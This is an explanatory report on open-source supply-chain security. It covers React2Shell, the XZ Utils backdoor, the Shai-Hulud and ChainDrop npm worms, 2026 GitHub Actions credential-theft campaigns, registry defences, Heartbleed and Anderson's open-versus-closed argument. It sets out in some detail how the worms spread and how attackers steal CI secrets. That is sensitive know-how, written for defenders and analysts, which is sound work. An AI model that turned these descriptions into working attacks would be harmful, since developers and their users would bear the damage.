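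Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Next.js is a popular framework built on React. In *Security Advisory*, its developers Story and Markbåge (2025) urged owners of any application that was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December, roughly a day after the announcement, to change its passwords and keys.

*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (Kino and Yano, 2026), a report from Japan's computer emergency team, describes a break-in by several attackers. The visible sign was a defaced website, but there was also more serious damage that was harder to see, so the report advises victims to look for earlier intrusions as well as install the patch.

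Since 2021, CISA has published a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and required civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set deadline. CISA added React2Shell on 5 December, two days after the flaw's announcement. The catalogue helps an agency with hundreds of known flaws decide which to fix first. A listing comes too late for the first victims, because CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence that attackers have used it.

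Months later, 29% of organisations were still vulnerable to React2Shell and 46% to Log4Shell, the security firm Orca Security reported. The figures come from 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe, according to *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps* (Williams, April 2026).

Orca's 46% is compatible with Contrast Security's finding that 12% of Java applications contained vulnerable Log4j, because Orca counts organisations and Contrast counts applications. One neglected program is enough to make an organisation vulnerable. If an organisation ran five applications, each with an independent 12% chance of containing the flaw, it would have a 47% chance of having the flaw somewhere (1 − 0.88⁵). Both firms sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in these figures.

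### Code that a company has changed, copied or forked

An open-source licence lets a company alter a component, but a company that does so takes on some of the maintainer's work. Suppose a bank has edited fast-glob 3.3.3, the small file-finding component, so that searches skip a folder of customer records. If the maintainer released version 3.3.4 with a security fix, installing it would overwrite the bank's edit. A programmer would have to transfer the edit to the new version or copy the fix into the old one.

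Software tools can often combine the two sets of changes automatically. When both sets change the same lines, a programmer has to understand what each change was for and then test the result. If this took two days and happened six times a year, the bank would spend twelve working days a year on one small component. Twenty altered components would occupy more than one full-time employee. A bank that used fast-glob unaltered could usually install the new version with a single command.

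A company that copies a component into its own code may not hear about a flaw in it, since a scanner that checks only declared dependencies will miss the copy. Next.js contained React code copied in this way. When the React flaw known as React2Shell became public, the Next.js developers published a separate warning under its own number, CVE-2025-66478. The US National Vulnerability Database later rejected that number as a duplicate of React's.

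Two companies that sell scanning tools disagree about that decision. Endor Labs' *CVE-2025-66478* argues that it left a gap in detection, because standard tools look for React among a program's declared dependencies and miss the copy inside Next.js. Veracode's *Decoding CVE-2025-66478* defends it, arguing that separate alerts for every product that wraps the flawed code would overwhelm developers and lead some to try to repair the wrapper when they should update the React package underneath.

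Veracode's advice works for a framework that declares the React package as a dependency. Endor Labs has the better argument about Next.js, because updating a separate React package doesn't change the copy inside Next.js, so the user has to update Next.js itself. Other products also passed on the flaw. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team for EU institutions, named five other affected tools and included any third-party project that bundled the vulnerable packages, though nobody could list all of those projects.

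A company with a fork has to follow the original project's security work for as long as the fork exists. Public databases are not enough for this, because maintainers sometimes make a "silent fix", an urgent security patch without a CVE number. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats*, interviewed 15 practitioners at nine technology companies and describe firms that miss such fixes because they wait for a database entry. (CISA's catalogue doesn't help here either, because it lists only flaws with CVE numbers.)

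Scanning tools are unreliable even when a database entry exists. Yang and colleagues cite a test on Java projects in which vulnerability detection tools had an average F1 score as low as 0.475. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a tool finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that finds just under half of the flaws and is right in just under half of its alerts scores about 0.475.

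The easiest way for a company to avoid this upkeep is to persuade the original maintainers to accept its change, so that every later release includes it. The maintainers may refuse. Yang and colleagues describe a firm that offered its changes and was told to "use your own fork". They partly blame companies that have never learned to work with the projects they depend on. But maintainers can also have good reason to decline code that only one bank needs, since they would have to look after it for years. The study is based on 15 interviews, so it can show that some firms get stuck maintaining their own copies, but not how many do.

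### Backport gaps

Even a company that never modifies its copy and always installs the newest release can be running software with a known flaw. Sometimes maintainers fix a vulnerability on the main branch but never add the fix to the released version. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, calls this a backport gap. Anyone can read the fix in the project's public history, so attackers can learn about the flaw while users have no fixed release to install.

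Nisimi told Josh Bressers, host of a podcast on open-source security, that he had found such gaps in many well-known projects (*Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, 2026). In Nisimi's experience, maintainers usually know when a change fixes a security flaw, though Bressers suggested they might not. The note attached to the change often gives the number of the project's own security advisory, which helped Nisimi find the gaps and would help an attacker too.

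He blames the way small projects work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so a maintainer has to decide by hand where each fix should go. Some projects have automated copying fixes between versions, but the automation breaks or nobody remembers to apply the label that triggers it. Most volunteers would rather build features than maintain release tools.

Nisimi reported missing fixes "in the thousands", and his employer sells security tools. That count probably overstates the number of usable flaws, because a missing fix is dangerous only where an attacker can reach the old code, though he says some are serious.

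When a bank finds that a fix is in a project's main branch but not in its released version (a backport gap), it can ask the maintainers for a new release and wait, run the main branch with its unfinished work, or add the fix to its own copy of the released version. The last option is the fastest way to patch the flaw, but the bank then has to maintain an altered copy until the project releases the fix.

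## How attackers put malicious code into trusted projects

The flaws in Log4j, Struts and React were accidents that attackers exploited after someone found them. In a supply-chain attack, someone deliberately puts malicious code into software that the victims trust and install. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) divides these attacks into three phases: the attacker inserts code into a component or programming tool, the altered version spreads to its users, and the attacker uses the code against some of those users. Updating promptly fixes known flaws, but it can increase the risk from a supply-chain attack, because a bank that installs every new version within the hour will be among the first victims.

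Attackers have four main routes:

- They become maintainers. Someone does useful work under an invented name until the project hands over the right to publish releases, as happened at XZ Utils.
- They steal a maintainer's account. A thief needs the maintainer's password or an access token, a string of characters that lets a program log in without one. The Shai-Hulud worm spread this way.
- They publish packages of their own. An attacker could register a name one letter away from fast-glob and wait for typing errors, or offer something that looks useful. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that one campaign had published since August 2023. CNews' *Северокорейские хакеры распылили 1700 вредоносных пакетов в репозиториях PHP, Python, Go, Rust* (2026) attributes 1,700 malicious packages in four other languages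 to North Korean hackers. Model hubs have a similar problem with malicious model files.
- They compromise the build system, the machinery that turns source code into a finished release. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor while the company's software was being built. The source code stayed clean, the company signed the result with its own certificate, and some 18,000 customers installed it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

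Attackers compromised SolarWinds' build system even though the company sold closed software, so keeping code secret does not protect the build system. Attackers can also steal accounts at any company. The first and third routes depend more on openness, because anyone can submit code to an open-source project or publish on a public registry.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of open-source file compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, and about ten people were active in the project's chat channel.

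On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More changes followed that still look harmless in hindsight. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code) and found that Jia Tan worked mainly on documentation and translations. Such work attracts little scrutiny but still earns a contributor credit.

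In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. An account named Dennis Ens joined in, and both called for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care for the project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin did not hand the project over. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the two critics were probably fake identities, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The evidence is circumstantial, but no better explanation has emerged.

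By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first message, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. Jia Tan also took over some of the channels through which a warning might have arrived, redirecting bug reports from Google's automated testing service and later moving the project's website to a location Jia Tan controlled.

The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan added test files containing hidden code to the public repository, the online store of a project's files and their history. These files did nothing by themselves. Developers test a compression program on damaged and odd-looking files to check that it can handle them, so nobody expects to be able to read such files.

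The next day Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Linux distributors commonly build from a release archive, a single file that the maintainer prepares, rather than from the repository. The 5.6.0 archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a distributor built XZ for certain common kinds of Linux, the script unpacked the hidden code and put it into the finished program. Release archives often contain extra generated files, so the script's presence was not suspicious in itself.

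The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributors had modified it to work with systemd, which starts and stops programs on Linux, and systemd's library used XZ. This made XZ an indirect dependency of OpenSSH on those systems. Distributions that had not modified OpenSSH, such as Arch Linux, were not exposed. On affected servers, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands without logging in.

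On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ, which would have closed the attacker's route. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change five days later. Meanwhile, a checking tool was reporting memory errors on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan published a misleading explanation of the errors, repaired the backdoor and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jia Tan and another apparent persona then pressed distributors to adopt it quickly.

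Andres Freund, a Microsoft employee who works on the PostgreSQL database, had noticed that logins on his Debian test system used a surprising amount of processor time, and had also seen the memory errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a refused login took 0.807 seconds with the new version of XZ and 0.299 seconds without it. He traced the extra half-second to the planted code, warned distributors privately on 28 March and told the public the next day.

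By then the backdoor had reached Debian's test versions and a trial version of Fedora. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Afterwards Collin had to review almost three years of Jia Tan's work, and he confirmed that eight commits were malicious.

### Did openness cause the XZ attack or stop it?

Openness made the first steps easy. Jia Tan needed no interview, address or identity papers, and the public mailing list showed how overworked Collin was. A company would normally check a new employee's identity before letting them publish its software. Przymus and Durieux think such a patient infiltrator would be hard to detect in a commercial environment too, and a state can supply an agent with false papers. But placing an agent who has to turn up for work is more expensive and riskier than working through an email account.

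The project's dependence on one tired volunteer mattered at least as much. A second active maintainer could have reviewed Jia Tan's releases and made the complaints about slow progress less persuasive. After the attack, a long-standing contributor became the second maintainer.

The case for openness is that Freund, who did not belong to the project, could investigate it without anyone's permission. He could compare the release archive with the repository, find the commits that added the hidden files, and publish his findings for others to check. With a closed product, he could have measured the slow login, but he would probably have had to ask the supplier to explain it.

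Freund's first clue, however, came from a symptom on a running machine, not from the public code. The malicious release had been available for 33 days, and no reader had spotted the backdoor. Freund did much of his analysis on the compiled program, with tools that also work on closed software. If the attacker had written a faster backdoor, he might never have looked. Openness helped most after he became suspicious, when it let an outsider prove what was wrong and let distributors act on the proof immediately.

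The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* called the xz attack apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Similar attacks may have succeeded without being detected, and one lucky discovery is not enough to estimate how many.

### How a worm spreads through a package registry

Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim, compromised over 500 npm packages with no such patience. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describe how it worked:

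1. A developer installs an infected package. npm lets packages run a script during installation, so the malware can start before the developer has used the package at all.
2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, such as access tokens for GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their repositories, and keys to cloud services.
3. It sends them to the attacker and also uploads them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud.
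4. It logs in to npm as the developer, inserts itself into that developer's other packages and publishes new versions.

A developer who installs one of these versions can become the next source of infection. This kind of worm can start with one careless maintainer, and each victim's good reputation helps it spread.

Speed matters because infections can multiply, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each infected developer maintains four packages, and each package infects on average half a developer who also publishes packages. Each infection then leads to two more, so a worm that starts with one developer infects 256 more in the eighth round alone. If half of all developers had a safeguard that stopped the worm from publishing under their names, each infection would lead to only one more, and the worm would stop accelerating. If more than half had it, the worm would die out. Registries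 therefore gain a lot from a safeguard even if some developers never adopt it.

GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. It removed the compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the malware. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, reported that the worm had allegedly compromised even the npm account of CrowdStrike, a security company.

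A second version appeared in November 2025. It infected 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog figures reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If it could neither spread nor send out stolen data, it destroyed files in the user's home folder. Datadog's analysis does not show that this happened in every infection.

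In August 2026 a related worm, ChainDrop, infected much more popular packages. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, counted 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. One of them was keyv, a data storage component with 154 million downloads a week. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a far higher count of packages. The installs in the headline of *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) are the packages' combined normal traffic, which is a poor measure of how many machines the worm infected.

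Registries also struggle to keep out known malware. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that, after a 111-day pause, a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented got past npm's scanning in four new releases in September 2026.

### The attacks of 2026 on GitHub repositories

Many attackers in 2026 targeted software in the repositories where developers write it, before it reached any registry. GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on a project, runs jobs called workflows whenever the code changes. Workflows test the code and often publish releases, so they tend to have access to keys for cloud accounts and registries. An attacker who can alter a workflow can use it to steal those keys.

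In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that companies use to find vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* found that they had redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. A project set to use an old, trusted version could therefore receive the malware without updating anything. The code stole credentials and then ran the real scanner, so everything looked normal. Attackers also compromised a tool from the security company Checkmarx and one for the password manager Bitwarden. Sophos noted that such tools run with extensive privileges.

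On 18 May another campaign, Megalodon, made more than 5,700 malicious commits within six hours and affected over 5,500 repositories, according to ThaiCERT's *Megalodon Supply Chain Attack Impacts More Than 5,500 GitHub Repositories* (2026). GitHub was itself a victim that month. An attacker claimed to have taken about 3,800 repositories, and GitHub said in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine that this claim was broadly consistent with its investigation so far.

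Attackers can use credentials stolen in one attack to carry out another. The security company Wiz traced some of the tokens used in Gheist, a campaign it had tracked since 15 September, to the Trivy compromise. Mascellino (2026), in *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, describes how the attackers added workflows that printed a project's secrets into a log, then downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later.

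On 8 October two GitHub accounts added a workflow presented as a security audit to hundreds of repositories. It was a new form of GhostAction, a credential-stealing campaign first seen in 2025. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* that the victims included an Uber project, because its original author could still change it. Some of the repositories had been inactive for a decade.

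The attacker behind wfx-loot, which began on 10 November, first proposed a harmless-looking change from each stolen account to test whether the account had write access. The attacker then inserted a program that stole credentials, and usually removed it within minutes. Often the only trace was a missing number in the list of workflow runs (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). The program could also create new ways into a victim's cloud accounts that would still work after the victim replaced every stolen password and key.

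PolinRider relies partly on fake recruiters, who ask developers to run infected code as a job test. ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026) explains that malware on the developer's machine then rewrites the developer's existing commits but keeps the original author, message and date. As a result, colleagues who look through the project's history see nothing new.

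The counts for these campaigns come from security companies, and they measure different things:

| Campaign | What researchers counted | Attribution | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gheist | More than 13,500 malicious branches (parallel versions of code) from over 850 accounts | None given | Mascellino |
| GhostAction, 2026 version | A malicious workflow in tens of thousands of repositories | None given | Poireault |
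| wfx-loot | 4,837 stolen accounts and 61,764 repositories tested for access | Unknown, but probably not GhostAction's operators | Zorz |
| PolinRider | 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts | North Korea | ThreatRoundup |

The number of repositories the attacker tested in the wfx-loot attack overstates the damage. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the security company SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. The credential stealer is known to have run in at least 1,835, according to a later count in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, or about 3% of those tested. These figures leave out private repositories, which outside researchers cannot see. Nobody has explained how the attacker obtained the hijacked accounts.

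Companies that only install open-source packages were at less risk from these campaigns than one might infer from the totals. When the security company Socket published its findings on GhostAction, it had seen no malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the main registries for Python and Rust. The wfx-loot code did get into one published PHP package and a Go module, though in the Go module it was in a file that normal builds never run. The more immediate victims were organisations whose own developers had lost control of their accounts. Attackers could still use the stolen keys to publish malicious releases later.

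Researchers have linked some poisoned packages to states. In August 2026 attackers released a malicious version of arrayref, a popular Rust package, with an added dependency that fetched malware from a remote server. Researchers linked the attack to North Korea based on similarities to earlier attacks (Arghire, 2026, *Rust Supply Chain Attack Linked to North Korean Hackers*; Poireault, 2026, *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack*). Palo Alto Networks' research group thinks criminals use worms to steal whatever they can find, while North Korean groups use registries mainly to get into companies (quoted in The Hacker News' report on PolinRider, 2026).

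### Which defence closes which route

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so a stolen password is much less useful. After a wave of account takeovers, GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code on its site would need two-factor login by the end of 2023. A fake login page can still capture a six-digit code from a phone, so GitHub advises npm maintainers to use WebAuthn, as Datadog Security Labs explains. WebAuthn is a login standard that ties the second proof to the genuine website.

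However, a program that publishes with a stored token usually needs no second factor, and Shai-Hulud exploited this. GitHub therefore decided to make npm tokens expire within seven days. In May 2026 it also introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Staged publishing would interrupt the worm at step 4, but maintainers have to turn the feature on.

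Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without storing a long-lived registry token, so an attacker who searches the build system won't find one to steal. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package, and the workflow proves its identity for each release. PyPI introduced this in April 2023 and npm in July 2025. It does not help if the attacker controls the approved workflow. ChainDrop began this way, when attackers compromised keyv's release process and published the malicious version 6.0.0 through trusted publishing.

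Maintainers can also sign their releases digitally, which lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. A signature does not protect users if the key holder is malicious. On the day the XZ backdoor became public, Liguori (2024) warned in the mailing-list discussion of Freund's report that the attacker evidently had the project's signing key and could have altered older archives too. The malicious update that SolarWinds' customers received also had a valid signature.

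Signed provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file, information that an ordinary signature doesn't include. If distributors had required it from XZ, Jia Tan could not have slipped in an archive prepared by hand without forging the statement or changing the public build process, where others might have noticed. For keyv 6.0.0, a provenance statement could have been accurate even though the release was malicious, because the project's own workflow published it.

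Reproducible builds help detect tampering in the build system. Developers set up the build so that the same source code always produces an identical file, which lets independent parties build the software themselves and compare results. Most SolarWinds customers could not do this because the source code was closed. If they had been able to, their own copies would have differed from the altered update. The same principle works for release archives, and after the XZ attack Arch Linux began building XZ from the repository rather than from the release archive. But reproducible builds do not reveal malicious code in the source, because everyone who builds from that source gets the same malicious program.

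Waiting before installing a new version protects against malicious code however attackers inserted it, provided that someone else detects it in time. Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it. Security fixes are exempt, which gives attackers a reason to disguise a malicious release as a security fix.

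A three-day wait before installing new releases would have been too short to stop the XZ backdoor. Debian's much slower process did protect users of its stable edition, because new versions spend a long time in test editions first, and Freund found the backdoor while it was still there. Waiting also works only if someone else examines or runs the new version sooner. Automated scanners can examine a release on its first day, but Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running the new version.

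GitHub has also made it harder for malware to spread quickly. Version 12 of npm, announced in June 2026, doesn't run installation scripts by default. This blocks the first step of worms like Shai-Hulud, though malicious code can still run when a developer uses the package. GitHub acknowledges that no single measure stops these attacks, and since 28 July it has also held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. The hold stopped every Gheist run that Wiz examined in public repositories, but it doesn't cover private ones. Even with the hold in place, wfx-loot ran in more than 1,800 public repositories in November.

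An attacker who publishes a lookalike package can meet security requirements such as two-factor login, public builds and a signed, honest statement of where the package came from, because the account and the malicious code are both the attacker's own. The best protection is for a company to let its developers install only packages that somebody has checked, though checking each new component takes staff time. Even then, a reviewer would probably have approved XZ Utils, which had a long record and a maintainer whom everyone had reason to trust.

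## Whether public source code is safer than secret code

Andres Freund could prove that XZ Utils contained a backdoor because the project's code and history were public. Log4j's code was also public, but nobody reported its flaw for eight years. Engineers have long disagreed about which case is typical. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of cipher systems to assume that the enemy knew the system and to rely only on the secrecy of the key.

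### The case for many readers and the case for secrecy

The programmer Eric Raymond made the best-known argument for openness in *Release Early, Release Often*, where he described how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project in its first years. Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day and treated his users as fellow developers. Raymond summed up the method as "Linus's law": "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In his longer and more careful version, if there are enough testers and developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. Torvalds added that the person who finds the problem and the person who sees the fix are often different, and that finding the problem is harder.

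Raymond argues that people can look for bugs in parallel. Programmers who write a program together have to coordinate constantly, but bug hunters only need to talk to the maintainer. They also use the program in different ways and know different things. Suppose one user in 500 has the right background to recognise a particular bug. The chance that at least one user can recognise it is 2% with 10 users and 86% with 1,000.

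Openness also makes it harder for a supplier to keep quiet about a flaw, and it may make programmers more careful, since strangers will read their work. But Raymond was writing about bugs in general, and people whose programs crash have a reason to complain. A security flaw often causes honest users no trouble. For example, people who typed their real names into a login box saw no sign of the Log4j flaw. Someone has to look for such a flaw, and Linus's law doesn't explain who will.

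The case for secrecy starts with the fact that attackers can read public code too, and that an attacker needs only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, illustrated this in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* with a hypothetical system that has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker looking for any one of them needs about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 of the bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only one in a thousand.

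Closed software has the same weakness, but publishing the code shortens the attacker's search. It also shows which parts are new, and experienced testers know that most bugs are in new code. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, so they may never look closely at dull code such as the Linux driver for a smart-card reader, whereas a hostile government could pay people to study it for months. Defenders of openness can reply that a large enough community may include someone interested in such drivers.

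### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between computers, including HTTPS connections to many websites. On 7 April 2014, its developers disclosed a flaw, soon known as Heartbleed, in a feature that lets one computer check that the other is still there. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the second sends the message back.

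OpenSSL never compared that number with the real length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the byte along with whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That might include passwords or the private key that the site uses to prove its identity. Anyone who stole the key could impersonate the site and, in many cases, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The fix was a simple check that discards any message whose stated length is too large.

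According to *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, a German graduate student wrote the code containing the Heartbleed bug as an unpaid volunteer, and a British consultant approved it. The code was added to OpenSSL on the last day of 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Thousands of large companies used the library for free, but none reviewed the code after its release. Every member of the OpenSSL team but one had another full-time job.

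Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw on 21 March 2014, after it had been in the public code for almost 27 months. Google repaired its own servers that day and told OpenSSL on 1 April. The next day a security firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently. When OpenSSL's developers learned that two groups had found it, they decided to release the fix. Some large companies had received a private warning by then, but Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, had not.

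*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, provides the best measurements of the damage. It estimates that between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before the team's first scan, two days after the disclosure. The upper figure counts the HTTPS sites that still supported the feature (60%) and ran server software known to be affected (91% of those). The lower figure comes from older records of which sites supported encryption options introduced in the same OpenSSL release.

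The most popular sites were fixed quickly. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and all but five of the 100 were safe within 22 hours. Across the million sites, 11% of those with HTTPS were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. In late April, more than half of the vulnerable machines on the internet were devices such as printers, firewalls and security cameras, whose owners often had no way to install a fix.

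Installing the fix did not help a site whose key had already leaked. Such a site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the digital document that vouches for the key. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% installed the fix within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% kept the old key, which made the new certificate useless as protection. (These figures leave out the most diligent sites, which had finished before the first scan.)

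Durumeric and colleagues also searched stored network traffic for attacks. They found none before the disclosure and the first 21.5 hours afterward. This is good evidence against widespread early scanning, but the records covered only four networks and had gaps, so they can't rule out a careful attacker who chose a few targets. The team later counted 5,948 attempts, though about two-thirds came from two public services that checked servers for the flaw.

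Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, researchers ran an experiment in which they emailed a random half of the operators whose servers were still vulnerable, listing the affected machines, and left the other half for later. After eight days, 39.5% of the operators who had received the email had begun to install the fix, compared with 26.8% of the rest. The email made a difference even though Heartbleed had been in the news all month. Several operators explained that they had meant to fix everything but had missed those machines.

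Two days after Heartbleed was disclosed, people were still claiming that open-source software was inherently more secure. *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014) said this idea "needs to be squashed". Heartbleed refutes the simple version of Linus's law, because almost nobody read the code even though plenty of people could have. It is weaker evidence that secret code is safer. Microsoft's closed web server did not have the flaw, but neither did GnuTLS, an open-source alternative to OpenSSL.

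Someone would probably have found Heartbleed even if OpenSSL had been closed source, although the security specialist Dan Geer, quoted in *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (Schneier, 2014), thought that nobody would have known about it. Durumeric's team could tell whether a server was vulnerable by sending it one odd message, and an outsider could have tested a closed library in the same way. Secrecy might have mattered more after the discovery, since the owner of a closed library could have fixed the flaw without telling anyone.

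### Anderson's equivalence argument

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under standard assumptions about how testing improves software, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof starts with a single bug that testers run into at an average rate of ε per hour. The chance that the bug is still there after t hours of testing is e^(−εt). Multiplying this chance by ε gives the bug's contribution to the program's failure rate, ε·e^(−εt).

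Testers have probably removed the easy bugs by then, and the very hard ones almost never show up. Most failures therefore come from bugs that take roughly t hours to find. Suppose the program has bugs of every difficulty, with as many that take between 10 and 100 hours to find as between 100 and 1,000. The number of bugs with a rate near ε is then proportional to K/ε, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with. Adding up all the contributions gives the failure rate:

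∫ (K/ε) · ε · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t

So doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate. In security terms, a failure is an attacker's discovery of a usable flaw.

If keeping the source code secret makes every bug λ times harder to find, testers find only as many bugs in t hours as they would in t/λ hours with the source, so more bugs remain. An attacker who had the source would then find bugs at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t. But the attacker doesn't have it either and works λ times more slowly, so the rate is K/t, the same as for public code.

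Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. At λ = 5, a bug that took 10 minutes to find takes 50 minutes, and one that took 42 minutes takes three and a half hours. The table shows what happens after 10,000 hours of testing, with K set to 1 for simplicity.

| Who has the source code | What the testing is worth | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and attackers | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
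| Neither | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Testers only | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

Under these assumptions, a company is safest if its testers have the code and attackers do not, and least safe if outsiders test the software without the code and a thief later steals the code.

The result depends on software having many independent bugs, which people find at random and developers fix at once. Anderson never thought that real software met all these conditions. He compared his theorem with one in economics, which shows that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions of mobile-phone licences raised huge sums in Britain and very little in the Netherlands, and the theorem helped economists see where to look for the reason.

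### What upsets the balance

A software company's own testers normally have the source, which seems to put most closed products in the table's best row. Anderson thought this advantage faded quickly for a large product. Thirty employees who each test for 1,000 hours put in 30,000 hours. If 30,000 outside users each try the product for 200 hours, they put in 6 million hours. Even if secrecy made them 100 times less effective, their work would still equal 60,000 hours of testing with the source. The employees' testing matters more for a product with few users, such as a booking system for forty hospitals, or when the company keeps testing with the source long after release.

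The assumption that developers fix bugs as soon as someone finds them does not hold when patching is slow. Anderson believed that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches. A published fix can help attackers target users who haven't installed it, as happened with React2Shell.

Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded from this that finding and disclosing flaws may do more harm than good. If a program has so many independent flaws that fixing one hardly makes it safer, disclosure does little for patched systems and makes unpatched ones trivial to attack. But flaws left alone don't always stay hidden. Two groups found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, after more than two years in which nobody had reported it.

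Suppliers of closed-source software also delay fixes. Anderson had long dealt with companies that kept quiet about flaws and shipped a fix only when publicity forced them to. His team once warned a supplier about a flaw before publishing it, and the supplier spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

The two sides may also put in very different amounts of effort. In the model, t is the time that people actually spend testing, so publishing code increases t only if somebody reads the code. Very few of the many people who could have read OpenSSL's code did so. AI tools can now do some of this tedious reading, but they can do it for attackers as well as maintainers.

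Secrecy can also make a system brittle when its flaws resemble one another. Banks use special cryptographic processors to protect the PINs of cash-machine cards. The processors' design was fairly obscure, and for most of two decades few people outside the payment industry studied them. This kept away attackers, but also people who might have improved the design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

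### How long flaws stay in open-source code

If having many readers made flaws easy to find, flaws in popular projects would not last long. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tested this in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), using 11 well-known open-source projects written mainly in C or C++. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities whose fixes they could identify. For most of these, they estimated when the flaw had entered the code from when developers had last changed the lines in and around the fix.

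The team checked its method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average was only 117 days too long. The results for six of the projects, converted to years, show how much they differ:

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The browser code behind Google Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
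| Firefox | A web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | The core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | An encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | A programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump | A tool for examining network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All vulnerabilities in the 11 projects | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

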